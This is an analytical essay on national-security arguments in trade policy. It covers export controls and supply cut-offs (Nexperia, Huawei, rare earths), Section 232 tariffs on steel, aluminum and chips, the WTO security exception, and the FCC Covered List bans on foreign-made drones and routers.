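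Wingtech was already on the Entity List, an American list of companies that need a license to receive US technology. In late September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which included Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The Dutch government then invoked a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying it wanted the company's chips to remain available in an emergency. Within days, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting.

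Volkswagen and Volvo warned that they might have to close factories. Honda stopped or slowed production at plants in North America, and Nissan cut output at one Japanese plant by 900 cars one week and planned to cut another 1,400 the next. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that about 3,500 of the 7,100 workers at three European plants of the car parts maker Bosch went on leave or shorter hours. China eased the export ban in November, after the meeting between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

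The problem was the supply of Nexperia's chips, not the chips themselves. They had passed carmakers' demanding reliability tests, so carmakers couldn't quickly switch to untested alternatives. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, blames Washington for acting without its allies. That seems fair, but the Dutch also took control of a supply chain that ran mostly through a plant in China, which they could not control. In their defense, Dutch officials feared that Wingtech would move more of Nexperia's technology and production to China, and doing nothing might have left Europe more dependent later.

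More than a year on, the Dutch and Chinese halves still operate separately. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026), Nexperia's interim chief executive said the Chinese half has looked for other sources of wafers, while the Dutch half has gained customers who want chips that don't pass through China.

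### Huawei's loss of chips

The United States had already used the same kind of power against China. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, but chipmakers abroad could still make the chips Huawei designed. The US government restricted this in May 2020 with the sanctions that led Britain to reverse its decision on Huawei. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020.

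Huawei had built up a stock of chips, and in mid-2020 it briefly sold more phones than any other company. But in 2021 its revenue fell by about 29 percent, and revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by about half. Part of that drop came from the sale of its Honor phone brand, which Huawei could no longer supply. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, though the chip was several years behind TSMC's best. By 2024 Huawei's total revenue was close to its 2020 peak.

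American power came from the design software and manufacturing machines that nearly every advanced chip factory needed. Market shares in chipmaking would not have predicted it, because TSMC's factories were in Taiwan and the United States made few of the world's advanced chips.

### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known account of this kind of power is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). It argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to connect where everyone else already is. This concentrates power that many people had expected trade and finance to spread. A government with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

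Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran had great difficulty getting paid for its oil.

China's export licensing system lets Beijing refuse a sale and requires applicants to disclose where the material is going. The EU's security research institute says China used its controls in 2025 to gather strategic information, including details of production (EUISS, 2026). A government that knows which factories buy which magnets can target its next cut-off much more precisely.

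The usual reply is that a supplier weakens this power by using it, because customers leave suppliers who threaten them. Japan relied on China for more than 90 percent of its rare-earth imports in 2010. After the cut-off that year, Japan funded mines abroad, stockpiles and research, and its reliance fell to about 60 percent. Aguilar and colleagues argue that Beijing would avoid a total ban because it could drive buyers away permanently, and that partial, temporary restrictions are more plausible.

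Customers do find other suppliers, but slowly and incompletely. Japan was short of yttrium fifteen years after its first warning, because its overall progress on rare earths had not given it another source of that metal. A dominant supplier can also ruin newcomers with low prices. According to the USCC, cobalt fell from $40 to $15 a pound between 2022 and 2023 as Chinese producers expanded, and the only cobalt mine in the United States closed. Partly for this reason, the Pentagon guaranteed the American company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for two magnet metals for ten years. The Chinese price at the time was $88.

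How fast customers can leave depends on the kind of hub. A bank that leaves SWIFT by itself gains little, because the other banks still use it. A refinery is useful even with only one customer, so governments can replace Chinese refining if they are willing to pay and wait. If cut-offs are likely to be short and partial, governments don't have to replace all of it. An 18-month stockpile would greatly weaken the threat.

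The threat to cut off supply can work even when no shortage follows. In 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on chip design software and postponed its ownership rule while it was negotiating over rare earths. Giving up a security measure to keep factories supplied is a harm that estimates of lost output leave out.

### A rival, an ally and a vulnerable place

Relying on a rival is the most obvious danger, because a rival may deliberately cut off supply when it would do the most harm. The best protection is to have other suppliers that the rival doesn't control.

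An ally has less reason to stop supplying, but it may put its own people first in an emergency. In March 2020 Germany restricted exports of medical masks, even to its neighbors. An ally may also depend on the rival, so buying from the ally helps only if it can keep producing when the rival stops selling. *How vulnerable is the euro area to restrictions* (Banin, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2025) reports that the euro area gets a significant share of its rare earths through intermediaries, particularly American companies that themselves rely on China. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) warns that factories built in the United States by companies from allied countries in East Asia may still need Chinese inputs.

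Taiwan poses a different problem because it is a friendly supplier in a dangerous location. Taiwan's TSMC had about 70 percent of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs in 2025, according to the Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026). China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The island imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the factories without damaging them. It also has frequent earthquakes, although TSMC had most of its machines running again within days of a very strong one in April 2024.

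Buyers need factories outside Taiwan to protect against a blockade, because vetting TSMC's owners or inspecting its chips would not keep the chips coming. The United States has subsidized new factories because, according to NIST's *National Security*, the country "made none of the world's most advanced chips" when the pandemic caused a shortage. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 it still sent some of them to Taiwan for packaging, a dependence much like Nexperia's on Dongguan.

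### When an import ban causes the shortage

A country that bans imports from a supplier imposes a cut-off on itself. In the shortage example, suppose the supplier of 80 units has a one in five chance of stopping sales during the next ten years. The expected gap is then 0.2 × 280 = 56 units, whereas an immediate ban on that supplier makes the gap of 280 units certain.

A gradual ban can avoid a shortage. If the government lowers permitted imports by 10 units a month, other makers can fill the gap as fast as it opens. Supporters of bans are right that those makers may never expand without a promise that cheap imports won't return. But buyers can offer similar assurance through long contracts or guaranteed prices, and governments can do so through tariffs. Any restriction should tighten no faster than alternative supplies can grow. Congress gave agencies five years to stop buying certain Chinese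 chips, which looks more sensible if the fear is losing supply than if it is a backdoor.

The fear that a supplier could stop supplying is easy to confuse with the fear that its products contain backdoors. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told the USCC in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) that China was exploiting America's reliance on its supplies, and immediately added that Chinese hardware contained backdoors. She also cited an estimate that about 41 percent of the Pentagon's weapon systems and infrastructure supply chains rely on Chinese semiconductors. That figure is some evidence of dependence, though it doesn't show how many of the chips are hard to replace, and it is not evidence that any of them contain backdoors.

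As with the F-35's magnet, a response that addresses one fear can be wrong for the other. If the chips are sound but China might stop selling them, the quickest protection is to stockpile them now. That would make matters worse if the chips contained backdoors. Beijing apparently sees the value of stockpiles, since it warned foreign companies in 2025 that they could lose their supply of rare earths if they stockpiled them.

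## Loss of domestic industry as a security harm

In its broadest meaning, "national security threat" covers imports that shrink the industry a country would need in a war or other emergency, even if the products are flawless and their makers friendly. A country whose stockpiles run out during a war will need factories to make more supplies. The fear is that when domestic factories close, skilled workers and suppliers will disappear too.

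Even economists who favor free trade have long accepted part of the argument that losing domestic industry can harm security. In 1776, Adam Smith made an exception for industries necessary to defense, because he considered defense "of much more importance than opulence." It is hard to decide which industries qualify, since nearly all of them sell something to the military.

### What the argument has to establish

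The argument has three steps, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The country would need the product in a plausible war | Monthly quantities of each grade, from war plans or recent wars | Weapons contain some of it |
| The country could not rebuild its capacity in time | Time to build plants and train workers, set against stocks, allies' output and factories that could switch products | Factories have closed |
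| Imports caused the loss | Domestic makers lost sales to imports and would expand without them | Output or employment has fallen |

Rebuilding takes longest when very little of an industry is left, because experienced workers have to train the new ones. As a rough model, suppose output can double every d months. The time it takes to get from current output C to wartime need N is then:

months = d × log₂(N / C)

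If an army needs 100,000 drones a month and output can double every six months, an industry that makes 10,000 a month reaches that rate in about 20 months. If imports have cut the industry to 1,000 a month, it needs about 40 months. Factory closures cause no such delay if the remaining output still exceeds the wartime need.

### Section 232

The main American law built on this argument is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commerce Department investigates a product, consults the Secretary of Defense and reports within 270 days. If it finds a threat, the President has up to 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do. Neither the department nor the President has to identify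 a hostile government or act.

The law does not define national security, but it lists factors that officials must consider. The defense factors match the argument fairly closely. They include the projected production needs of defense, domestic industry's capacity to meet them, the supply of workers and materials, and the effect of imports on all of these.

The U.S. Code's *Safeguarding national security* requires officials to recognize that the nation's economic welfare is closely related to its security. They must also consider how foreign competition affects individual industries, including unemployment and the loss of skills, investment and government revenue.

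On a narrow reading of Section 232, unemployment matters only when it weakens defense, for example because welders leave the trade and shipyards can't replace them. On a broad reading, serious economic harm is itself a security harm. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the statute directs officials to determine "whether such weakening of our internal economy may impair the national security," and they would have nothing to determine if a weaker economy always impaired it. But judges have rarely held Presidents to the narrow reading. In CSIS's *Section 232 Explained*, William Reinsch calls the Section 232 tariffs the hardest of President Trump's tariffs to defeat in court, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a President about what threatens security.

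### Steel and aluminum in 2018

In January 2018 the U.S. Commerce Department concluded that steel and aluminum imports threatened national security. In the steel report, its Bureau of Industry and Security argued that plant closures limited the capacity available in an emergency, and that global overproduction led by China would further weaken American mills. Commerce counted ten steel furnaces closed since 2000 and a 35 percent fall in steel employment since 1998.

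In a memo responding to the Commerce Department, the Department of Defense estimated that the military needed about 3 percent of US steel production and about 3 percent of US aluminum production. It did not believe Commerce's findings affected its ability to get the steel or aluminum it needed. If a war had raised military demand tenfold, the military would have needed about 30 percent of US output of each metal.

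Defense Secretary James Mattis nevertheless agreed with Commerce that imports based on unfair trade practices impaired national security by eroding the manufacturing base. His reservations were about the effect on allies, and he recommended going ahead with tariffs on steel and waiting on aluminum, according to *U.S. Defense Department says prefers targeted steel, aluminum tariffs*.

Commerce justified the tariffs by considering much more than military demand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commerce Determines Steel and Aluminum Imports Threaten to Impair National Security*, earlier investigations had generally considered only defense needs, although a 2001 case on iron ore and steel also looked at broader industry trends. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary found that steel imports were "weakening our internal economy" and that American mills had to run at 80 percent of capacity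 or more, which Commerce considered the minimum for the industry's long-term viability. That is a reasonable target for keeping steel companies in business, but it isn't an estimate of how much steel a war would take.

Commerce had better evidence for a few specialized products. It said that only one American company still made the high-quality aluminum alloy needed for military aircraft, and only one made the steel used in electrical transformers. If either closed, the country might not be able to replace it for years. That would justify protecting those two products, but Trump put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum generally, including metal used in fence posts and beer cans.

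The tariffs also fell heavily on allies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* notes that China ships little steel or aluminum directly to the United States. In 2024, Canada supplied more than a fifth of American steel imports and half of aluminum imports. Defenders of the tariffs reply that Chinese overproduction lowers prices everywhere, so Chinese steel sold in one country pushes that country's own steel toward the American market. The economic argument is sound, but it is an odd reason to treat Canadian metal as a security threat, because a separate US statute counts Canadian factories as part of America's defense industrial base.

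Most commodity-grade steel and aluminum now faces a 50 percent tariff. In 2025 Trump extended the tariffs to the metal in finished goods, including motorcycles and lawn mowers. The Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), which supports the tariffs, argues that imported finished goods take away the steel industry's customers, so exempting them would undermine the industrial base needed for defense. These imports probably do take away customers. But by this reasoning, a lawn mower is a security matter because it contains steel, and steel is a security matter because a small part of it goes into weapons.

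Manufacturers that use steel are part of the industrial base too. The US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that, in 2021, tariffs on steel and aluminum raised American output of the metals by about $2.2 billion and reduced output in industries that use them by about $3.5 billion.

### The semiconductor action

In January 2026 Trump applied Section 232 to chips. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), reports Commerce's finding that the United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it requires. The proclamation describes chips as essential to radar, missile guidance and all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure.

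The case for chips is much stronger than the one for steel, because domestic output falls far short of demand and a new chip plant takes years to build. But the proclamation gives no figure for how many chips the military would need in a war. By common estimates, the military buys only 1 or 2 percent of the chips sold in the United States. Commerce's full report might contain that figure, but the department had not released it when the tariff took effect, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore US Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. The law requires the department to publish the unclassified parts but sets no deadline.

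The cause of the decline is also debatable. A 2020 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group found that America's share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. It also found that building and running a plant cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and that government incentives accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the difference. The association wanted American subsidies, so it had an interest in this result. If the study is right, much of the lost capacity went to friendly countries that subsidized chipmaking.

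The 25 percent tariff is narrow. It covers certain advanced chips, such as the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X named in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). It exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and industrial uses. According to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), computer processing units worth US$143 billion entered the country in the first half of 2026 without incurring any meaningful tariff.

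Because of its many exemptions, the tariff falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States," according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. In December 2025, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The tariff appears meant to collect that share as the chips pass through the United States. The proclamation also rules out the refund that importers can usually claim on goods they re-export. The tariff may raise money, but taxing chips bound for China doesn't give American buyers a reason to choose domestically made chips.

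A second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in US production, is the measure that could affect American factories. Commerce was due to send Trump an update on data center chips by July 1, 2026, but Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found in late August that it had not been published. Stan also cites an estimate by CCIA, the technology trade association, that ending the data center exemption would cost about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay tariffs and that the rest should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

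The broader tariff was still a threat in early December. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump, after a ceremony for the expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, warned that companies without American plants could face rates of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the company announced another $100 billion for the site, bringing the potential total to $365 billion. The tariff threat may have contributed to this investment, but earlier subsidies and demand for AI chips may have too.

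Tying relief to American plants makes sense for this harm. A TSMC factory in Arizona adds to the skills and machines available in the United States even though its owner is foreign. Moving a factory to the United States would be much less reassuring if the fear were a backdoor.

Measures against one harm can also undermine measures against another. Solidigm, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SK hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory chip plants in New York, partly funded by revenue from SK hynix's plant in Dalian, China. According to Lee, Solidigm dropped the plan after SK hynix struggled to get American approval to send more chipmaking equipment to Dalian. Washington withheld the licenses as part of its effort to limit China's chipmaking. The United States lost two planned factories of the kind that Section 232 is supposed to encourage, though withholding the licenses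 may still have been the right decision.

### The World Trade Organization's security exception

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep tariffs below agreed limits and not to discriminate among one another. Article XXI of their main agreement on goods makes an exception for any action a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations."

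Sweden invoked this exception to protect its industrial base long before the chip tariff. In 1975 it limited imports of shoes and rubber boots, arguing that falling domestic production threatened its emergency planning. Other countries doubted that the quotas were justified, and Sweden ended those on leather and plastic shoes in 1977.

The United States maintains that each state judges its own security and that a trade panel has no right to review that judgment. It reads the words "considers necessary" as applying to the whole of the WTO's security exception, including whether an emergency exists. The first WTO panel to rule on the exception rejected that reading in April 2019. Ukraine had brought the case after Russia barred Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that a state largely decides for itself what its security requires,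 but that a panel can determine objectively whether there is a war or emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met that description. The panel also required governments to invoke the exception in good faith, with at least a plausible link between the measure and the security interest. The further a situation is from war, the more specifically a government has to explain what it is protecting.

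In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the US tariffs on steel and aluminum in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had cited the worldwide glut of both metals as an emergency. The panels held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in the severity of its effect on international relations, and that the glut was not. The US government rejected the rulings and said that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement." In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019 because Washington had blocked appointments. The rulings are therefore not binding.

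Both positions have a serious weakness. If governments may protect an industry only once an emergency has begun, they may be too late, because an industry can decline over decades of peace. They still have other options in peacetime, such as buying weapons from domestic makers and paying factories to keep spare capacity. The American position would leave the United States with no legal answer when other countries make the same claim, as China does when it cites national security for its export controls on rare earths.

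### Shells, drones and subsidies

Supporters of industrial protection can point to the war in Ukraine, which has used up weapons far faster than Western planners expected. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States made about 14,000 155-millimeter artillery shells a month. Ukraine has at times fired that many in two or three days. Three years after the invasion, American output was about 40,000 a month, well short of the Army's goal of 100,000. The shortfall is strong evidence that a rich country can badly need a product and be unable to expand production in time.

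America's shortage of artillery shells is poor evidence against imports, because foreign competition did not close its shell factories. The Pentagon had ordered few shells, so manufacturers had no reason to keep spare machines and workers. The United States stopped making the explosive TNT in 1986 and later relied largely on Poland for it. Steady orders would have done much more to maintain shell production capacity than a tariff on shells, which would have had very little effect.

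Drones fit the argument much better. American companies once hoped to lead the consumer market, but 3D Robotics, then the best-known American maker, stopped making drones in 2016 after the Chinese company DJI cut its prices. Consumer drones use the same kinds of motors, batteries and cameras as cheap military drones, and Ukraine reported making about two million drones in 2024. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker. Skydio assembled its drones in the United States, but without domestic makers of the parts, it had to ration customers to one battery per drone.

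Chinese subsidies strengthen the claim that imports caused some of these losses. The economists Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur estimated that China gave its shipbuilders around $90 billion between 2006 and 2013. Most of the resulting growth took business from shipyards in other countries. An efficient company can lose to a subsidized rival, and once its workers have left, it may not recover when the subsidies end. Nikakhtar, the former Commerce official, told Congress's China commission that more than 700 items are essential to US national security and that China dominates most of their supply chains. Such a list helps officials decide what to examine, but it doesn't show which items American factories couldn't make in time.

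Protecting an industry doesn't reliably produce wartime capacity. Since 1920, American law has required ships that carry goods between US ports to be built in the United States. American yards now build far less than 1 percent of the world's commercial shipping, at several times the foreign price. Supporters of the law answer that there would be even fewer yards without it, which may be true.

### When any weak industry can pass

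Critics object that nearly any struggling industry can pass the test, because most products have some military use and such an industry can usually cite closed factories and foreign competitors. In 2018 a coalition of free-market groups called the security case for the metals tariffs "thin," according to the R Street Institute's *Memo shows Mattis backed Commerce findings on steel, aluminum*.

The record gives them some support. The Congressional Research Service counts 26 Section 232 cases between 1962 and early 2017. The government found a threat in nine of them, eight of which involved petroleum. From 2017 to early September 2026, Commerce found a threat in 16 of the 17 investigations it completed. The higher rate might mean only that administrations chose well, since they choose many of the products they investigate. But the products include lumber, as well as kitchen cabinets and bathroom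 vanities, which have faced a 25 percent tariff since October 2025. Reinsch thinks the cabinets "don't pass the laugh test," though he finds a plausible security connection for most of the other products.

Reinsch also argues, more practically, that even if the United States depends dangerously on a foreign product, a tariff could make things worse by raising costs for the American manufacturers that use it. The administration apparently recognizes this risk. It chose negotiations over immediate tariffs for aircraft and critical minerals, and in October 2026 did the same for wind turbines and robotics, according to Newsroom America.

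If the complaint is about subsidies, other trade laws address it more directly. American officials can impose extra duties on imports after showing that they were subsidized and that the subsidy injured a domestic industry. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers unfair foreign practices more generally. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed Section 301 duties over South Korea's excess manufacturing capacity, though Ahn (2026), writing in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that chips and other goods already under Section 232 are exempt. The case for such duties does not depend on whether Korean factories threaten national security.

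Some defenders of Section 232 want to keep its definition flexible so that the government can respond quickly to new threats. That is a fair reason to leave the list of products open, since few people in 1962 would have thought of drones. But it doesn't justify letting officials add a product without publishing an estimate of wartime need for it.

### Would an ally or a stockpile be enough?

One way to separate a security concern from ordinary protectionism is to ask whether the concern would disappear if an ally or a stockpile supplied the product. If so, the problem is dependence on a risky supplier, and the country doesn't need its own factories. If the concern would remain, anyone making the argument should be able to explain why without mentioning domestic jobs or profits.

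| Product | Would a stockpile be enough? | Would allied supply be enough? | What remains of the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steel | Largely, since it keeps for years | Yes, especially from Canada | Very little |
| Boots | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| TNT | For a time | Only if allies don't need it themselves | A case for one or two domestic plants |
| Cheap military drones | No, since designs soon become outdated | Partly | A strong case for domestic production, including parts |
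| Advanced chips | Partly, but there are many types and they age | Depends on where the ally is | A strong case for some capacity away from Taiwan |

For some technologies, such as drones, a stockpile isn't enough. Ukrainian makers change their drones' radios and software every few weeks because the Russians learn to jam them. Last year's drones might be nearly useless, so an army needs engineers and factories that can keep changing the design. Allies could do some of this work, but in a shared war they would want the same drones at the same time.

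Whether making chips in the United States improves security depends on which ally supplies them now. American plants would make the supply less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan. A tariff that pushes Samsung to move memory production from South Korea, a treaty ally, to the United States needs a further justification. The threat of North Korean artillery might be one, since much of South Korea's industry is near the border, but a factory in Japan or Germany would also reduce that risk.

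The industrial-base argument now also affects products that officials restrict under communications law. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes the FCC's Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy," and the agencies behind the router ban want companies seeking exemptions to submit plans for American production. Home routers can be stored for years, and allied countries can make them. Anyone who defends making them domestically as a wartime need would have to identify a relevant feature that routers share with drones but not with boots.

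## How vague definitions distort bans on foreign-made devices

The industrial argument reached home routers because officials changed how they use the FCC's Covered List. From March 2021 until late 2025, every entry on the list named a company, starting with Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025, officials have also added whole categories of foreign-made equipment. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes this as an expansion beyond specific high-risk suppliers. Officials can justify a ban on one company by its conduct and owners, but a category may include hundreds of makers that share nothing except where they work, so the case for banning it depends almost entirely on how clearly officials describe the harm.

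### From company names to places of production

The change began with drones. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress gave security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from DJI and another Chinese drone maker, Autel, belonged on the list. On December 21, 2025, the agencies sent the FCC a broader answer that covered every foreign-produced drone and critical drone component, as well as the two companies' equipment. The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, quotes the dangers the agencies listed, including surveillance, terrorism, attacks on infrastructure and large gatherings, supply disruption, and harm to the domestic drone industry.

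| Date | Addition or change | What decides whether a device is covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2025 | Drones and critical components; all communications and video equipment from DJI and Autel | Place of production, or the maker's name for DJI and Autel |
| March 23, 2026 | Home routers | Any major stage of production abroad, including design |
| July 2026, in effect October 13 | Devices containing "logic-bearing" components from listed companies | Name of the component's maker |
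| July 28, 2026 | Power inverters and advanced robots | Failure to meet the federal "Buy American" standard |
| August 20, 2026 | Narrower definition of inverters | Grid connection, remote link and failure to qualify as domestic |

Law firms noticed that officials were changing the legal tools they used as well as the products they targeted. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) suggests that the administration has begun to use the Covered List in place of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules. Unlike those rules, the Secure Networks Act doesn't require a link to a foreign adversary or advance notice to the companies affected. Goel and colleagues call the Covered List "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind."

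The July vote on components, by contrast, produced a more specific rule. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* described the plan as reaching all of a product's parts, but the rule that took effect is narrower. It covers only logic-bearing parts, and only if the company that made them is named on the list and could not itself get approval for the finished product. It doesn't matter who assembled the device or where. In October, FCC staff blocked two products containing parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

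This rule contains most of a threat model. The actor is a company officials have already singled out, and the access path is a part that can process instructions, unlike the magnet in the F-35. The rule's main weakness is practical, because manufacturers have no central list of the suppliers, including subsidiaries, whose parts would get a product blocked.

### Two harms and one body of evidence

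In the router determination, the security agencies name two unacceptable risks. The first, "a supply chain vulnerability" that could disrupt the economy, critical infrastructure and national defense, is mostly a claim about dependence. The second, "a severe cybersecurity risk" that someone could use to disrupt infrastructure and harm Americans, is about sabotage and spying.

All the evidence the agencies summarize concerns the second risk. They cite a NIST report on what can happen when someone takes over a router, a 2016 government alert that called devices like routers the "attack-vector of choice," and the Flax and Salt Typhoon campaigns. They also cite a 2024 Microsoft report about hackers who guessed passwords through hijacked routers.

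The case for dependence consists of three general statements: routers are essential, 96 percent of Americans use the internet, and most of the routers in American homes and businesses come from abroad. The agencies support the last statement with two news stories about TP-Link. They don't estimate how many routers come from each country, how long American stocks would last, or how quickly other makers could expand. Internet Governance Project (2026), a blog run by academics who study internet policy, mentions a Commerce Department study that put 85 percent of the router supply chain in China. The determination doesn't cite that figure, though it would be useful evidence of dependence.

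When definitions are vague, reports of hacking are used in place of evidence about supply. The hijacking of a router doesn't show whether replacements will be available next year. Old routers keep working, so officials would also need to explain why a shortage would become serious before other makers could produce enough replacements.

The evidence doesn't fit the cybersecurity claim very well either. The ban covers customer-installable routers intended mainly for homes, not the large telephone-network routers that Salt Typhoon broke into. Volt Typhoon did hijack small routers, but mostly outdated ones from American brands. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that hacked routers are a real danger, but concludes in *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (2026) that none of the cited evidence makes country of production, by itself,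 a useful proxy for that danger. That seems right on the published evidence, though the agencies may also have classified evidence that they don't mention.

The agencies made some of their evidence less useful by describing it imprecisely. Microsoft reported that TP-Link had made most of the hijacked routers in its 2024 case. The agencies' determination describes them as routers "produced outside of the United States." Microsoft's finding might support action against TP-Link if the company's share of hijacked routers exceeded its share of all routers. The agencies' description doesn't distinguish TP-Link's routers from any other foreign-made router, including one from Finland.

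The determination mentions China only in the titles of sources cited in its footnotes. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* observes that the Covered List's category bans formally treat all countries alike, though they are widely understood to target China. If China is the concern, the important evidence is about who controls each maker and its software. The agencies set that question aside when they applied the ban regardless of the producer's nationality.

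The agencies wrote that the country should not give foreign actors "potential built-in backdoors." When the FCC quoted the sentence in its public notice, it changed the phrase to "a built-in backdoor." Dropping "potential" made the argument sound stronger than it was, because the agencies cite no confirmed case of a router maker planting a backdoor.

### A claim that evidence can't count against

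Wallsten points out that almost no consumer routers come from American factories. People usually cite one exception, some Starlink routers that SpaceX says it makes in Texas. Nearly every hijacked router in the United States will therefore be foreign-made, regardless of why it was vulnerable.

Suppose that 99 percent of American home routers come from abroad. Let r be the chance that hackers take over a foreign-made router, divided by the chance for a domestic one. The foreign-made share of all hijacked routers is then:

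share = 0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01)

Suppose 99 percent of the routers in use are foreign-made. If foreign-made and American-made routers are equally risky, 99 percent of hijacked routers will be foreign-made. If foreign-made routers are twice as risky, that share rises to 99.5 percent, and if they are half as risky, it falls to 98 percent. An investigator who finds a network of hijacked foreign-made routers has therefore learned almost nothing about whether American factories would make safer ones.

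Individual makers also have trouble answering the claim. A Finnish company could show that no hostile government has influence over it, but the determination applies regardless of nationality. It could show that it fixes flaws within days, but the agencies did not base the ban on any maker's record. It could point out that nobody has found a backdoor in its products, but the agencies are worried about potential ones. The company's only options are to move production or ask for an exemption.

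Courts have offered little help so far. In February 2026 DJI (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review its listing. The government asked the court to dismiss the case because FCC staff had issued the listing and the full Commission had not yet reviewed it. In April DJI (2026) opposed dismissal and asked the court to put the case on hold instead. The FCC faces no firm deadline for its own review. It only carries out the security agencies' determinations, so a company that wants to dispute the risk must start with a body that made no finding about that risk.

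DJI got slightly further in a separate case over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had found that DJI contributes to China's defense industrial base, but it blacked out its entire explanation in the public record. On August 14 the D.C. Circuit held that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for this finding, as Godoy and Freifeld (2026) reported in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*. The judges told the lower court to reconsider but rejected DJI's three other arguments, according to McNabb (2026) in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, and DJI stayed on both lists. Secret evidence can be good evidence, and the lower court may now examine the classified record. The router determination is public, so anyone can read its reasons, but no fact about a particular router would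 contradict them.

### What the router ban leaves in place

The ban applies only to new models. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), stores may keep importing and selling models the agency approved earlier, so the ban does not cover the old routers that hackers have relied on.

The Internet Governance Project argues that the ban could make router security worse. New routers are more likely than old ones to install updates automatically and to reject software that the maker hasn't signed. If fewer new models reach the market and prices rise, people will keep their old routers longer. The ban covers more than devices from adversary countries, contrary to the group's description, so its concern about prices is stronger.

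Supporters could answer that a ban on new models is a first step that replaces foreign-made routers gradually, as models change every few years. This is a good answer if the harm is dependence, because new factories also take years to build, but a weaker one if the harm is hacking, because the ban does not require American-made routers to be any safer than the ones they replace.

The ban also nearly blocked security updates. FCC rules treat some software changes as modifications to an approved device, and makers may not make such modifications to equipment on the Covered List. FCC staff had to suspend this restriction so that makers could keep fixing flaws. Wallsten reports that the waiver for routers lasts until at least March 2027. The waiver for inverters and robots lasts until January 1, 2029 (Thompson Hine 2026). If the router waiver expired without a replacement, the ban would leave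 routers unpatched, and hackers look for unpatched routers.

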